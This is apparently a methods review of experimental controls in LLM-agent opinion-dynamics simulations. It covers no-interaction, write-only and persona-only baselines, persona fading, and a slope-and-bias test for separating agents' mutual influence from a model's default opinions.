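| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 90% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 / 0.41 | 0.51 / 0.26 | 60% / 100% |

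No isolated agent left its side, so repeated questioning alone cannot explain why 40% of the Opus 5 agents in discussion did. Half of those agents crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended at exactly neutral. The paper describes the isolated personas as stable and attributes agents' loss of conviction to interaction. That seems right for changes of side, but it is only partly right for the distance agents moved, because isolated Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved about half as far as those in discussion.

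Displacement can also mislead because it ignores direction. GPT-4.1 agents moved about equally far in both conditions, but the isolated population ended more spread out (0.85) than the population that held discussions (0.75), so discussion probably limited the spread. Without the isolated population for comparison, opposition would seem to have made the agents in favor of subsidies more extreme, since their average rose from +0.67 to +0.91 during discussion.

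The interaction effect also depends on the personas. For Opus 5 it was practically zero with the original ten and −0.23 with the committed ones. The original agents had nearly agreed without discussion, so there was little disagreement left to remove, and the earlier null result does not mean that Opus 5 agents are unaffected by their peers. For Sonnet 5 the effect was +0.09 with the original personas and −0.09 with the committed ones. Discussion helped keep the milder original agents apart but brought the committed agents together, so a study that used only one set of personas would have found only one of these effects.

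### What disappears along with the peers

The isolated agents in the electric-vehicle experiment also wrote no statements, which Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If writing an argument makes a Sonnet 5 agent restate its position more firmly, writing alone could explain the +0.09.

Isolated agents also have much shorter prompts. Adding ten statements per round moves the persona further from the end of the prompt and makes it a smaller part of the text, which could weaken the persona's influence regardless of what the statements contain. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) makes a related distinction between conversations in which another agent tries to persuade the model and tasks in which the model only reads or does research, and treats both as possible sources of changed beliefs.

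In simulated social media, a no-interaction control may also remove platform features such as ranking. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared agents that saw a feed of one another's posts, ranked by likes, with agents that saw only the topic. The feed made the wording of the final posts slightly more alike, by 0.008 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, this difference combines the effect of reading posts with the effect of ranking them. Adding a condition with a randomly ordered feed would separate the two effects.

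### Writing without readers

In a tighter control, isolated agents write as much as the others, but no other agent sees their text. Fadel and colleagues used this version with three small open models and four political topics. In the solo runs, each of the 25 agents wrote a reply in each of ten rounds and saw only its own previous reply. Agents in the groups did the same but also read their neighbors' replies.

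The solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average, compared with 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on the network. Almost all of the solo loss happened between rounds 1 and 2, when variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315. Variance then stayed nearly flat, unlike the steady decay in the formula above. The early drop may be due to the prompts, which told agents in round 1 to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance but left out this instruction in later rounds. A before-and-after comparison of the groups alone would mistakenly include the effect of this change in the effect of discussion. Both conditions had the same change of prompt, so subtracting the solo result removes its effect as long as it acts similarly in both.

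Mean absolute opinion, the measure of extremity, started at 0.70, fell to 0.60 when agents wrote alone and rose to 0.78 when they discussed in groups. The interaction effect is the difference between the group and solo results, 0.18. This is larger than the groups' raw rise of 0.08, so the control strengthens the case for interaction here.

Zheng and colleagues found the reverse when they added a write-only control to their study of personality questionnaires. In each of 30 rounds, a solo agent reasoned about the budget in private, reconsidered its reasoning from another angle, and then gave its best current view. The researchers instructed it not to address or imagine anyone else. Each solo run used 720 calls for writing and 240 for updating memory, the same totals planned for the runs with conversation.

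| Budget scenario | No writing or conversation | Solo writing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community grants | 0.76 | 1.45 | 1.68 |
| Workforce transition | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.63 |

Solo writing reproduced about three quarters of the average drift in questionnaire answers that seemed to come from interaction under the simpler control. The remaining drift was 0.23 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). With eight runs with conversation and five solo runs per scenario, the comparison could miss a real effect of that size.

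The solo prompts may also have been too strong a control, because asking an agent to reconsider from another angle invites it to change its mind in a way that ordinary writing does not. The two conditions used the same number of calls but may have differed in the amount of text, which the earlier runs did not record. They did differ in how wording changed. In the grant scenario, agents' wording became more similar within conversation groups than between them, while in the solo runs the gap between within-group and between-group similarity stayed flat. So conversation clearly spread vocabulary, even if most of the questionnaire drift did not depend on interaction.

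### Neutral text of equal length

Isolated agents in a write-only control still read less than interacting agents do. In the study by Fadel and colleagues, each agent in a fully connected group read 24 replies of up to 128 tokens each, or up to about 3,000 extra tokens per round. A researcher can make up the difference by giving the isolated agents the same amount of text that takes no position.

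Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested how much such text matters. They asked six small open models factual and reasoning questions, then asked again after inserting different material. They always took the model's most likely answer to eliminate sampling noise. The figures are the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
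|---|---|
| A plain request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer from an expert panel | 79.4% |

Adding six lines of reminders that contained no answer nearly doubled the losses. A study that compared peer messages with a plain request would count those extra losses as social influence. The reminders weren't perfectly neutral, though, since lines such as "Please review the question carefully" can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

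The much larger jump came from stating an answer at all, whether or not it was attributed to a speaker. Neutral text for an opinion experiment must therefore contain no view on the question, which is hard to ensure. A passage on how long electric cars take to charge gives no opinion about subsidies, but an agent could easily treat it as an argument against them. A passage on medieval pottery avoids this problem, but it may distract the agent from the topic in a way that real messages would not. Using both kinds of passage would show whether the choice affects the results.

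Even one round without a peer can be a useful control. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a model stated its confidence in a claim, then answered again either after seeing a peer's confidence or without seeing it. If the model were averaging, its new answer would lie between its own number and the peer's. Across eight models, 22% to 68% of the answers fell outside that range. Dhayalkar then counted only those that went against the model's drift without a peer. The share dropped from 41.4% to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was below 13% for seven of the eight models. The stricter count may miss some overreactions, since a peer can push an answer further in the direction it was already going. Still, much of what looked like an odd response to peers was consistent with the models' own drift.

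### A separate baseline for each claim

A control run on one issue can't be used as the control for another. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents discuss a four-day working week, the agents ended at a dispersion of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for electric vehicles. Either discussion had a stronger effect on the four-day week, or the agents would have spread out less on that issue without any discussion. Finding out which would require isolated agents to answer questions about the four-day week.

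The clearest measurements of how baselines vary come from *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, by Nasim and Fay. In each round, thirty agents each read the short opinions of four others and then rewrote their own. Two competing campaign agents, one arguing for a claim and the other against it, had equal budgets for messaging individual agents. The campaigns lasted 25 rounds, followed by eight rounds without campaign messages. For each of eight claims, the researchers also ran 20 populations with no campaign, using the same networks, personas and starting attitudes every time.

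The populations without a campaign started identically but drifted differently on each claim. On a scale from −1 to +1, average opinion fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. Agents generally drifted toward rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. They moved least on contested claims, such as the claim that remote work lowers productivity.

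These shifts are large compared with the effects of the campaigns. On the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change when both sides campaigned. A researcher who used the baseline from the child mortality claim would misjudge the effect of the MMR campaigns by 0.30. For comparison, Nasim and Fay tested nine combinations of early, late and sustained spending on a contested claim about economic growth and carbon emissions, and the largest advantage for the supporting side was 0.15. That side did best when the two campaigns were active at different times. The wrong baseline could not have erased this pattern, but it could have changed its size and sign.

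Even with a matched baseline, a campaign may not argue for the side it was assigned. On MMR, 97% of the messages from the agent assigned to support the claim argued that it was false, so the experiment had measured two campaigns against the claim. The researchers found this by having a separate model classify each message without being told which side had sent it.

The no-campaign populations also lost 29% to 45% of their variance on every claim, and the size of the loss was almost unrelated to the size of the drift (a correlation of 0.17). This loss doesn't establish that the agents converged through conversation, because they were rewriting their opinions and answering under the model's default pull as well as reading one another. The baseline therefore isolates the effect of the campaigns but not that of interaction. To isolate interaction, Nasim and Fay would need a third set of agents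 that rewrote their opinions without reading anyone else's. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, which used different models and topics, solo writers lost 44% of their variance without any contact.

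## Persona-only controls: splits that were assigned at the start

If the prompts put five agents on each side of a policy, an even split after 20 rounds of discussion may only reflect those instructions. The committed GPT-4.1 agents, for example, all stayed on their assigned sides with or without discussion. Persona-only controls show how much of the final pattern the personas would produce without discussion, and which lines of the prompt are responsible.

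### What a persona tells an agent

Some personas state an opinion, such as "You hate Donald Trump". Others only imply one by giving the agent a political party or an occupation. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, one agent in the climate discussion worked at a factory that employs half the town. A persona can also include instructions for updating its opinion, as when Chuang and colleagues told agents to dismiss information that contradicted their beliefs.

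Many prompts combine these elements. For example, Fadel and colleagues gave each of their 25 agents a starting stance and an occupation, and told 13 of them that, like people, they give more weight to information that supports their beliefs.

Instructions about how an agent updates its opinion can determine the outcome without showing up in the agent's first answer. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) had 100 agents discuss whether AI should have human rights, with 20 starting at each of five stances from −2 to +2. In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and restated its own. When Ohagi told all the GPT-4 agents that they were stubborn and always thought they were right, the final distribution was almost identical to the starting one.

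Regressing each agent's new stance on its old stance and the average stance of the other five agents shows how directly the model followed the instruction.

| Persona given to every agent | Weight on own stance | Weight on others' stances |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| None | 0.724 | 0.526 |
| Easily swayed | 0.203 | 0.895 |

The stubborn agents kept disagreeing because their prompt told them to, so their disagreement says little about how GPT-4 agents influence one another.

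### Asking each persona alone

The simplest control uses isolated answers to predict the final opinions.

1. Give each agent its full persona and ask the question in a fresh session, perhaps 20 times. Call the average answer $a_i$.
2. Run the discussion and record each agent's final opinion, $y_i$.
3. Compute the share of the variance in final opinions that the isolated answers explain:

$$R^2=\frac{\left[\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(y_i-\bar y)\right]^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

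Here are six invented personas and two possible outcomes, on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked alone | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | |
| Discussion ends in a split | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0.96 |
| Discussion ends on one side | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0.86 |

For the split, $R^2 = 9^2/(7\times 12)=0.96$. The personas explain almost all of the variance in final positions, although the camps are a third further apart than the isolated answers were. In the other outcome, three agents changed sides and the personas still explain 86% of the variance. $R^2$ measures only whether agents keep their relative positions, so it misses a shift of the whole group.

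A stricter score treats the isolated answers as exact predictions:

$$1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-a_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

This gives 0.92 for the split and −9.7 for the one-sided outcome. A negative score means the isolated answers predict worse than assigning everyone the final group average. Reporting both scores distinguishes a split that the personas predicted from one in which only the ranking was preserved.

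Sampling noise can make personas look less important than they are. In the earlier example, where the intraclass correlation is 0.2, one isolated answer per agent would explain only 4% of the variance in a second isolated answer. Averaging 20 answers per persona raises this to about 17%, which is still low because the answer being predicted is a single noisy draw. The benchmark should therefore be how well isolated answers predict a fresh batch of isolated answers. With only six agents, even unrelated numbers give an average $R^2$ of 0.2, so a small group needs several runs.

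The same approach works for outcomes other than opinions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* gave agents personas based on a US election survey and asked each one alone whether it would follow members of either party. Agents with full personas strongly preferred their own party. When the same agents were then placed on a simulated social network, they formed virtually no ties across party lines, much as their answers alone had predicted. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between agents' ratings of their own party and the other party was also 15 points wider than the gap among survey respondents.

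### Starting everyone neutral

Another control removes the assigned opinions. The researcher deletes every line that states a view, tells all the agents that they are undecided, and keeps their occupations and backgrounds. The researcher then runs the population once with contact between agents and once without. Camps that form without contact must come from what the remaining personas imply or from the model itself. If camps form only with contact, the discussion helped create them.

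If no camps form, the original split depended on the assigned opinions, but contact may still have strengthened it. This control can show that contact creates a split, but it can't show whether contact widens an existing one, because agents that start out agreeing have no disagreement to amplify.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* used a partial version of this control, removing partisan lines in stages. Deleting the lists of people and groups that an agent loves or hates brought the warmth gap down to the survey's level but left the network segregated. Deleting party membership as well caused the largest rise in cross-party ties. Even then, the agents weren't neutral, because they kept lines such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal."

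Deleting the same partisan lines only from the public profiles that other agents saw had little effect, so the segregation came mostly from each agent's own instructions rather than from how others saw that agent. Agents interacted in all these populations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the segregation also depended on interaction.

The opposite approach keeps the assigned opinions and removes the personas. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) used five agents that differed only in their starting stance. Without personas to support it, the assigned disagreement gave way to averaging, and the agents' opinions followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly.

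### Trading opinions between personas

If every factory worker starts against a climate policy and every teacher starts in favor, a researcher can't tell whether the final split follows occupation or assigned stance. To separate the two, the researcher can shuffle the starting opinions among the personas, keeping the same number on each side, and run the population again. After several shuffles, a regression can compare how well each agent's persona and starting stance predict its final opinion. Some combinations will be odd, such as an oil executive who wants to ban oil, and the model's responses may reflect only the persona or only the stance. Running agents with the same combinations in isolation would show whether this happens.

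Fadel and colleagues kept the agents' occupations the same in every run but varied their starting stances using three random seeds. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. The average starting stance was close to zero both among agents told to favor information that supported their views and among the rest, so neither side had an advantage in stubbornness.

A null model in which agents only repeat their prompts predicts a final split of about 12 against 12. But in 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance at the end was on the same side. Only two runs ended with at least seven agents holding a strong view on each side. The assigned split mostly disappeared, so agents repeating their starting stances can't explain this experiment's main result.

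Ohagi's results followed the starting stances more closely. When agents mostly heard from more extreme agents on their own side, the GPT-4 population ended with 55 agents strongly against rights for AI and 45 strongly in favor. Ohagi then started 60 agents mildly in favor and ten at each of the other stances, and nearly 80 ended strongly in favor.

So the starting assignment had a large effect on the size of the camps. It doesn't explain why the camps became so extreme, since only 40 agents started at the ends of the scale in the original version and 20 in the altered one. But Ohagi didn't test isolated agents, so repeated answering could explain the shift toward the extremes as well as contact could.

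### Crossing personas with exposure

*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests the theory that people with minority views fall silent for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger. Its two-by-two design runs agents with and without a persona, and with and without social information, in all four combinations. In the experiment, 100 agents rated a movie from 1 to 10, one after another. Agents with social information saw the average of all earlier ratings, and agents with a persona had a short description of a person's interests and background. The models were GPT-4o-mini and five smaller open models. The movies were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't recall a film's reputation.

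Zhong and colleagues counted ratings of 6 or more as positive and tracked the size of the majority as ratings came in. They tested for a trend with Spearman's rank correlation and the Mann–Kendall statistic, which counts rises minus falls over all pairs of time points. They also measured how tightly the last 30 ratings clustered.

| | No earlier ratings shown | Average of earlier ratings shown |
|---|---|---|
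| No persona | Uniform from the start, with a bias toward positive ratings | Nearly uniform, locked in early on either the positive or the negative side |
| Persona | Varied throughout, with no trend | Varied at first, then increasingly dominated by the majority |

The agents with neither a persona nor social information agreed without seeing each other's ratings, so the useful comparison is between the two conditions with personas. Personas alone produced lasting variety, and showing agents the average rating reduced it, so personas alone can't explain the convergence.

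It is harder to conclude that the growing majority depends on a special combination of persona and history. Without personas, the ratings were already nearly identical, so there was almost no disagreement for averaging to remove. Personas may only have supplied that disagreement.

The trend measures disagreed in both conditions without personas, where Spearman's correlation was close to 1 and the Mann–Kendall statistic was close to 0. A majority that never changes should have no trend, but the paper's Spearman formula gives 1 for a constant series if the software ranks tied values in order of appearance. That would explain the mismatch, and it makes the Mann–Kendall results more trustworthy. Those results show a growing majority when agents had both a persona and the average.

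The experiment is also narrower than its name suggests, because it tests conformity to an average rather than the effect of a conversation. Every agent had to give a rating, so none could fall silent, and the only social information was a number labeled "Movie average rating".

### Changing the mix of personalities

Researchers can also vary the composition of a whole population. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of social networks, nearly all with 100 agents, varying the average level and spread of five personality traits. With the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline populations had an opinion variance of about 1.3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The variance was about 0.8 lower in populations with nearly identical personalities and about 0.3 higher in unusually varied ones. The varied populations also replied across opposing sides more often than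 the nearly identical ones, so they were less segregated even though their opinions were more spread out.

This establishes that composition matters in that model, but not that its effect depends on contact, because all 991 populations interacted. A hundred agents with varied personalities might give equally varied answers about gun control without reading any posts, and the design has no isolated populations to check this. Bin Tareaf makes a related point about the groups' accuracy on estimation tasks, noting that separating contact from composition would require varying contact independently.

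Two follow-up tests narrow the possibilities a little. The feed originally favored posts by agents with similar opinions, and 33 of 36 effects kept their direction when that preference was removed. The private opinion question had also told agents the average stance of the posts they had seen, so the measurement itself included a form of social influence. Without that reminder, 29 of the 36 effects kept their direction. The agents still read one another's posts in both tests, so neither can replace testing them in isolation. Running the same personalities with empty feeds would be a direct test, and each simulation takes only about three minutes.

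### How much a persona changes an answer

If a model mostly ignores its assigned personas, the agents agree from the start, and a researcher who assumed they began with different opinions may mistake their final agreement for social convergence. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that diverse personas don't guarantee diverse behavior, because models tend to act as an "average persona".

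How much a persona matters depends heavily on the task. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that persona variables usually explain less than 10% of the variance in text-annotation tasks. For survey answers, *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) calls the share sizeable. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared survey prompts that differed only in demographic details and found that the effect also varied by item, with most changing little and a few shifting more.

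An assigned persona can substantially affect political stances. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), it explained about 25% of the variance for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21% for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and 11% for o4-mini. However, *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that a task's narrative framing explains several times more of the variation in behavior than the persona does.

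Persona strength is easy to check before the main experiment. Bin Tareaf gave every configuration a 120-item personality questionnaire and required the scores to follow the intended order and differ by at least one point on a five-point scale. Llama-3.2-3B's scores followed the intended order but differed by only 0.35 points for openness and 0.71 for agreeableness, and its populations behaved almost identically whatever their composition. Bin Tareaf excluded the model because its personas were too weak to test anything, but the one-point requirement was added only after this case was discovered.

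Passing such a questionnaire doesn't prove that a persona is strong either. As Bin Tareaf points out, a model whose prompt describes it as highly extraverted can answer correctly just by reading the prompt. A stronger check is to ask the model about the experiment's topic, in words that don't appear in the persona.

### Personas that fade

A persona can also start strong and weaken. Say each agent's opinion is a mix of its persona's view $p_i$ and the model's default $m$, with weight $w$ on the persona:

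$$x_i=m+w\,(p_i-m).$$

The population's dispersion is then proportional to $w$. If the weight falls from 1 to 0.4 during a conversation, a dispersion of 0.50 falls to 0.20, even though no agent has persuaded another.

There is good evidence that personas fade during conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other. It also cites a finding that instructions to debate make personas less stable in groups, which is a problem for experiments that use debate to keep opinions apart. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models followed their personas steadily less faithfully, in dialogues well short of the models' length limits. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed mechanism is that the opening instructions have less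 influence as the conversation grows, and the model eventually reverts to its default responses.

If a no-interaction control uses short prompts, extra persona fading in the population that talks can be mistaken for an interaction effect. Adding neutral text to the control prompts to match their length helps, as does repeating the persona in every prompt. Fadel and colleagues repeated the persona each round and showed agents only the previous round's replies, so the prompts didn't keep growing. Opinion variance still continued to fall after round 2 in the groups but not among the solo agents, and an ever-longer conversation can't explain that later decline.

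*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to measure fading directly. The researcher asks a set of questions before the conversation and repeats them before each turn, using a separate call that includes the persona and the conversation so far, and keeps the answers out of the conversation. An opinion experiment would benefit from including questions unrelated to the topic. If a rural mechanic's views on car subsidies and on school uniforms both drift toward the model's default, fading is a more likely explanation than persuasion about subsidies.

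### Personas that matter only in company

One objection to the persona-only baseline is that some personas have no effect until agents interact. Ohagi's stubborn and easily swayed agents, for example, could give identical answers when asked alone for the stance in their prompts, so a persona-only control would show no difference. In a discussion, a stubborn population keeps its disagreements, while agents in an easily swayed one follow those around them. Subtracting the baseline would attribute the entire difference to interaction, although the researcher changed only the persona.

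Pairs of personas raise the same problem. *From Single to Societal* (2025) measures how often an agent with one persona adopts the stance of an agent with another. This rate can't be measured from isolated answers because it depends on both personas. Wu and colleagues add that interaction can amplify small individual differences, so a persona that explains little of the variance in isolated answers may still have a large effect on the group.

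How often this happens probably depends on the kind of persona. In the study of political stances, the assigned persona explained much of the model's stance but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity and opinion moved the model. Those personas mainly set an agent's stance, whereas Ohagi's instructions set how an agent responded to others and had a very large effect.

A persona-only baseline tests whether a split appears without discussion. If isolated agents reproduce the split, discussion wasn't necessary for it. If they don't, the baseline is missing something, but the persona may still have played a part. To find the persona's full role, researchers need to vary it both with and without contact between agents and compare the two effects.

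## Separating mutual influence from the model's own default opinion

Agents built on the same model share its default opinions, so they can converge without influencing one another. A no-interaction control can measure this effect, but the isolated population is never perfectly matched to the interacting one. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying only interacting populations and varying their initial opinions.

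If agents average one another's opinions, the group's mean stays roughly where it began, whereas if each agent moves toward the model's default opinion, the mean ends near that default wherever it began. The table shows three invented populations, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, for a model with a default of 70.

| Starting mean | Final mean, averaging only | Final mean, default pull only | Final mean, equal mix |
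|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Slope of final on starting mean | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average change | 0 | +20 | +10 |

A researcher who ran only the population that starts at 80 would have to tell apart final means of 70, 75 and 80, and sampling noise could easily hide the differences between them. Running populations from all three starting points makes the difference obvious.

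### The slope-and-bias diagnostic

Yang derives this test by adding a pull of strength $\eta$ toward the model's default $p$ to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where $\gamma$ is the weight on neighbors' opinions:

$$x(t+1)=\gamma\,W x(t)+(1-\gamma-\eta)\,x(0)+\eta\,p.$$

1. Take the mean over all agents. If every agent has the same total influence, mixing opinions leaves the mean unchanged, so the network $W$ drops out: $m(t+1)=\gamma\,m(t)+(1-\gamma-\eta)\,m_0+\eta\,p$.
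2. Let the population settle, so that the mean stops changing at some value $m^*$. Then $(1-\gamma)\,m^*=(1-\gamma-\eta)\,m_0+\eta\,p$.
3. Divide by $1-\gamma$ and write $\kappa=\eta/(1-\gamma)$:

$$m^*=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p.$$

A regression of the final mean on the starting mean therefore has a slope of $1-\kappa$. The bias, or average change in the mean, is $\kappa(p-m_0)$. A slope near 1 with a bias near 0 indicates averaging, and a slope near 0 indicates that the default determined the outcome. The bias alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is also 0 when the default equals the average starting point.

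The slope and the bias should be consistent. For Claude agents discussing whether the Earth is flat, the slope was −0.07, so $\kappa$ is about 1. The model rated the claim at about 2 out of 100 when asked alone, and the starting means averaged 48. The formula therefore predicts a bias of about 2 − 48 = −46, and Yang measured −46.2.

The diagnostic can't detect interaction by itself because the network drops out in step 1. Agents that never interact, and instead put the weight $\gamma$ on their own last opinion, have the same slope. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the slope is 0.8 in both cases, but isolated agents keep 80% of their original dispersion, while agents that average over the whole group keep 40%. A slope of 1 is therefore evidence of averaging only if dispersion also falls, since agents that ignored one another and never changed their minds would also have a slope of 1.

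The derivation also assumes that all agents have equal influence. If one agent is heard far more than the others, averaging moves the mean toward that agent's opinion. Randomly assigning starting opinions to positions in the network makes these shifts cancel over many runs.

A bigger difficulty is that some agents aren't anchored to their starting opinions. Yang tested this on Claude and GPT-5.5, the models whose opinions moved enough to tell, and found that the weight on the starting opinion was at most 0.08, while the latest opinion mattered far more. Without an anchor, even a weak pull $\eta$ toward the default compounds, and the slope after $T$ rounds is $(1-\eta)^T$. A pull of 0.05 gives a slope of 0.77 after 5 rounds, 0.36 after 20 and nearly 0 after 100. The same model could appear to be averaging in a short experiment and dominated by its default in a long one, so the slope is hard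 to interpret without the number of rounds.

Finally, the regression should use measured starting opinions, because agents don't always adopt the opinions they're assigned. Brockers and colleagues told a Llama model to write the thoughts of someone strongly opposed to vaccination. In one case it replied that, as a conversational AI, it didn't promote such views, and the resulting agent scored almost +2 on a scale where the intended opinion was −2.

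### Settled facts and debatable claims

Yang applied the diagnostic to six claims and four models, with five repetitions. The debatable claims concerned remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The table shows the bias in points out of 100.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four debatable claims (range) | −0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
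| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the debatable claims, all four models had slopes near 1 and almost no bias. On the two settled claims, Claude and GPT-5.5 populations moved strongly toward rejection, while Gemini populations averaged, even on the flat-Earth claim. Yang also counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, but its bias of −6.5 has a margin of only 1.8, which looks more like a weak pull toward a default opinion.

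The flat-Earth result could also be an effect of the scale's lower limit. The model's default is right at the bottom of the scale, so populations that fall for any reason will pile up there, wherever they started. To rule this out, Yang used three facts with answers inside the scale: the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (about 71), of the human body that is water (60) and of the air that is oxygen (21). Populations started at 15 or 90. If their answers about the Earth's surface rise to 71 from below and fall to 71 from above, the limits of the scale can't explain the convergence.

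| Model | Slope, Earth's surface | Slope, human body | Slope, oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen populations reached the correct answer from both directions on all three facts, which is clear evidence of default pull. Gemini populations mostly stayed where they started, although the model presumably knows how much of the Earth is covered by water, so knowing a fact evidently doesn't guarantee a pull toward it. Each cell comes from only three repetitions, and the two slopes of 0.72 varied a lot across repetitions, so the body-water results are particularly uncertain.

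Yang uses these results to reinterpret an earlier finding by Chuang and colleagues, who saw GPT-3.5 agents reach consensus and attributed it to the model's tendency toward accurate information. Yang argues that this explanation combines averaging between agents on debatable claims with a pull toward the model's default opinion on settled facts, and that the balance depends on the model. The dependence on the model is well supported. But Yang ran new populations on newer models rather than reanalyzing the original data, and Chuang and colleagues used only claims with known answers. The results are therefore a good reason not to extend the original conclusion to debatable claims or other models, but they don't show how much averaging took place in the original experiment.

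Researchers can also keep the starting opinions fixed and compare claims with different defaults. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* lists the model's default for each of its eight claims, from −0.99 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to +0.89 for the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. The populations without a campaign started identically on both but ended 0.30 apart. If $\kappa$ is the same for both claims, the formula gives

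$$\kappa=\frac{0.30}{0.89-(-0.99)}\approx 0.16.$$

After 33 rounds, these populations had moved about a sixth of the way to the model's default opinion. They may not have moved further because each agent's prompt included its starting opinion in every round.

### The response to one neighbor

To measure influence directly, Yang changes one neighbor's stated opinion, keeps the rest of the agent's situation the same and records the agent's new answer. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's answer on the neighbor's opinion. If the neighbor moves from 40 to 60 and the agent's answer rises by 3 points, the gain is 3/20, or 0.15. Default pull affects both answers equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

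The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude. Twenty repetitions were enough to separate most of these values clearly, and rewording the prompt made little difference. All five models therefore respond to a neighbor's message, at least when it contains a number.

The agents may not be responding to the neighbor specifically. An impersonal number moved DeepSeek slightly more than a neighbor did, and Claude's gain was 0.11 with a neighbor and 0.09 with an impersonal number. Yang concludes that the gain measures a response to evidence rather than something specifically social, though a number given without a reason may not even count as evidence. This is still an effect of contact, since agents encounter such numbers in one another's messages, but it doesn't show that they treat each other as people whose opinions matter.

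The gain also depends on the form of the message and the number of neighbors. When the neighbor gave a written argument instead of a number, the gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 but fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for DeepSeek. Five neighbors who all stated numbers moved Claude and GPT-5.5 about three times as much as one neighbor did.

### From one neighbor to a group

The one-to-one gain predicted group discussions badly. Yang ran free-text discussions among six agents and compared the final spread of their opinions. Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models with the lowest one-to-one gains, nearly reached agreement, with spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. Groups of the other three models stayed divided, with spreads of 59 to 76 points. These included DeepSeek, the model that a single neighbor had moved the most.

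A second measurement, group coupling, predicted the outcome correctly. It measures how far a group's written arguments move one agent. Group coupling was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but no more than about 0.01 for the rest. The difference between these two sets of models persisted in larger groups and on sparser networks. Across 16 models, including 11 with open weights, group coupling had a correlation of −0.70 with final spread, so populations with higher coupling tended to end closer together. About half the variation remained unexplained. Mixtral-8x22B, for example, had high group coupling, but its population stayed divided.

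The reversed ranking is less certain than the success of group coupling. Across the 15 models with both measurements, the rank correlation between one-to-one and group coupling was −0.48, with a p-value of 0.07, so the two might be unrelated. But even one clear exception is a problem for standard opinion models, in which agents add up or average their neighbors' influence. In those models, an agent that responds to one neighbor must respond at least as much to five who agree. DeepSeek's coupling was 0.27 with one written argument but close to zero with a group's written arguments. Both measurements used text, so the switch from numbers to text can't explain the drop.

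To find out how much agents influence each other in an experiment, researchers should therefore measure coupling with the same format and number of neighbors that the experiment uses.

### No movement away from opponents

In some theories of polarization, people who meet an opponent move further from the opponent's view, a response called backfire. Yang tested for it by giving a strongly opinionated agent a hostile neighbor. With each of the five models, the agent either moved toward the neighbor's view or did not move.

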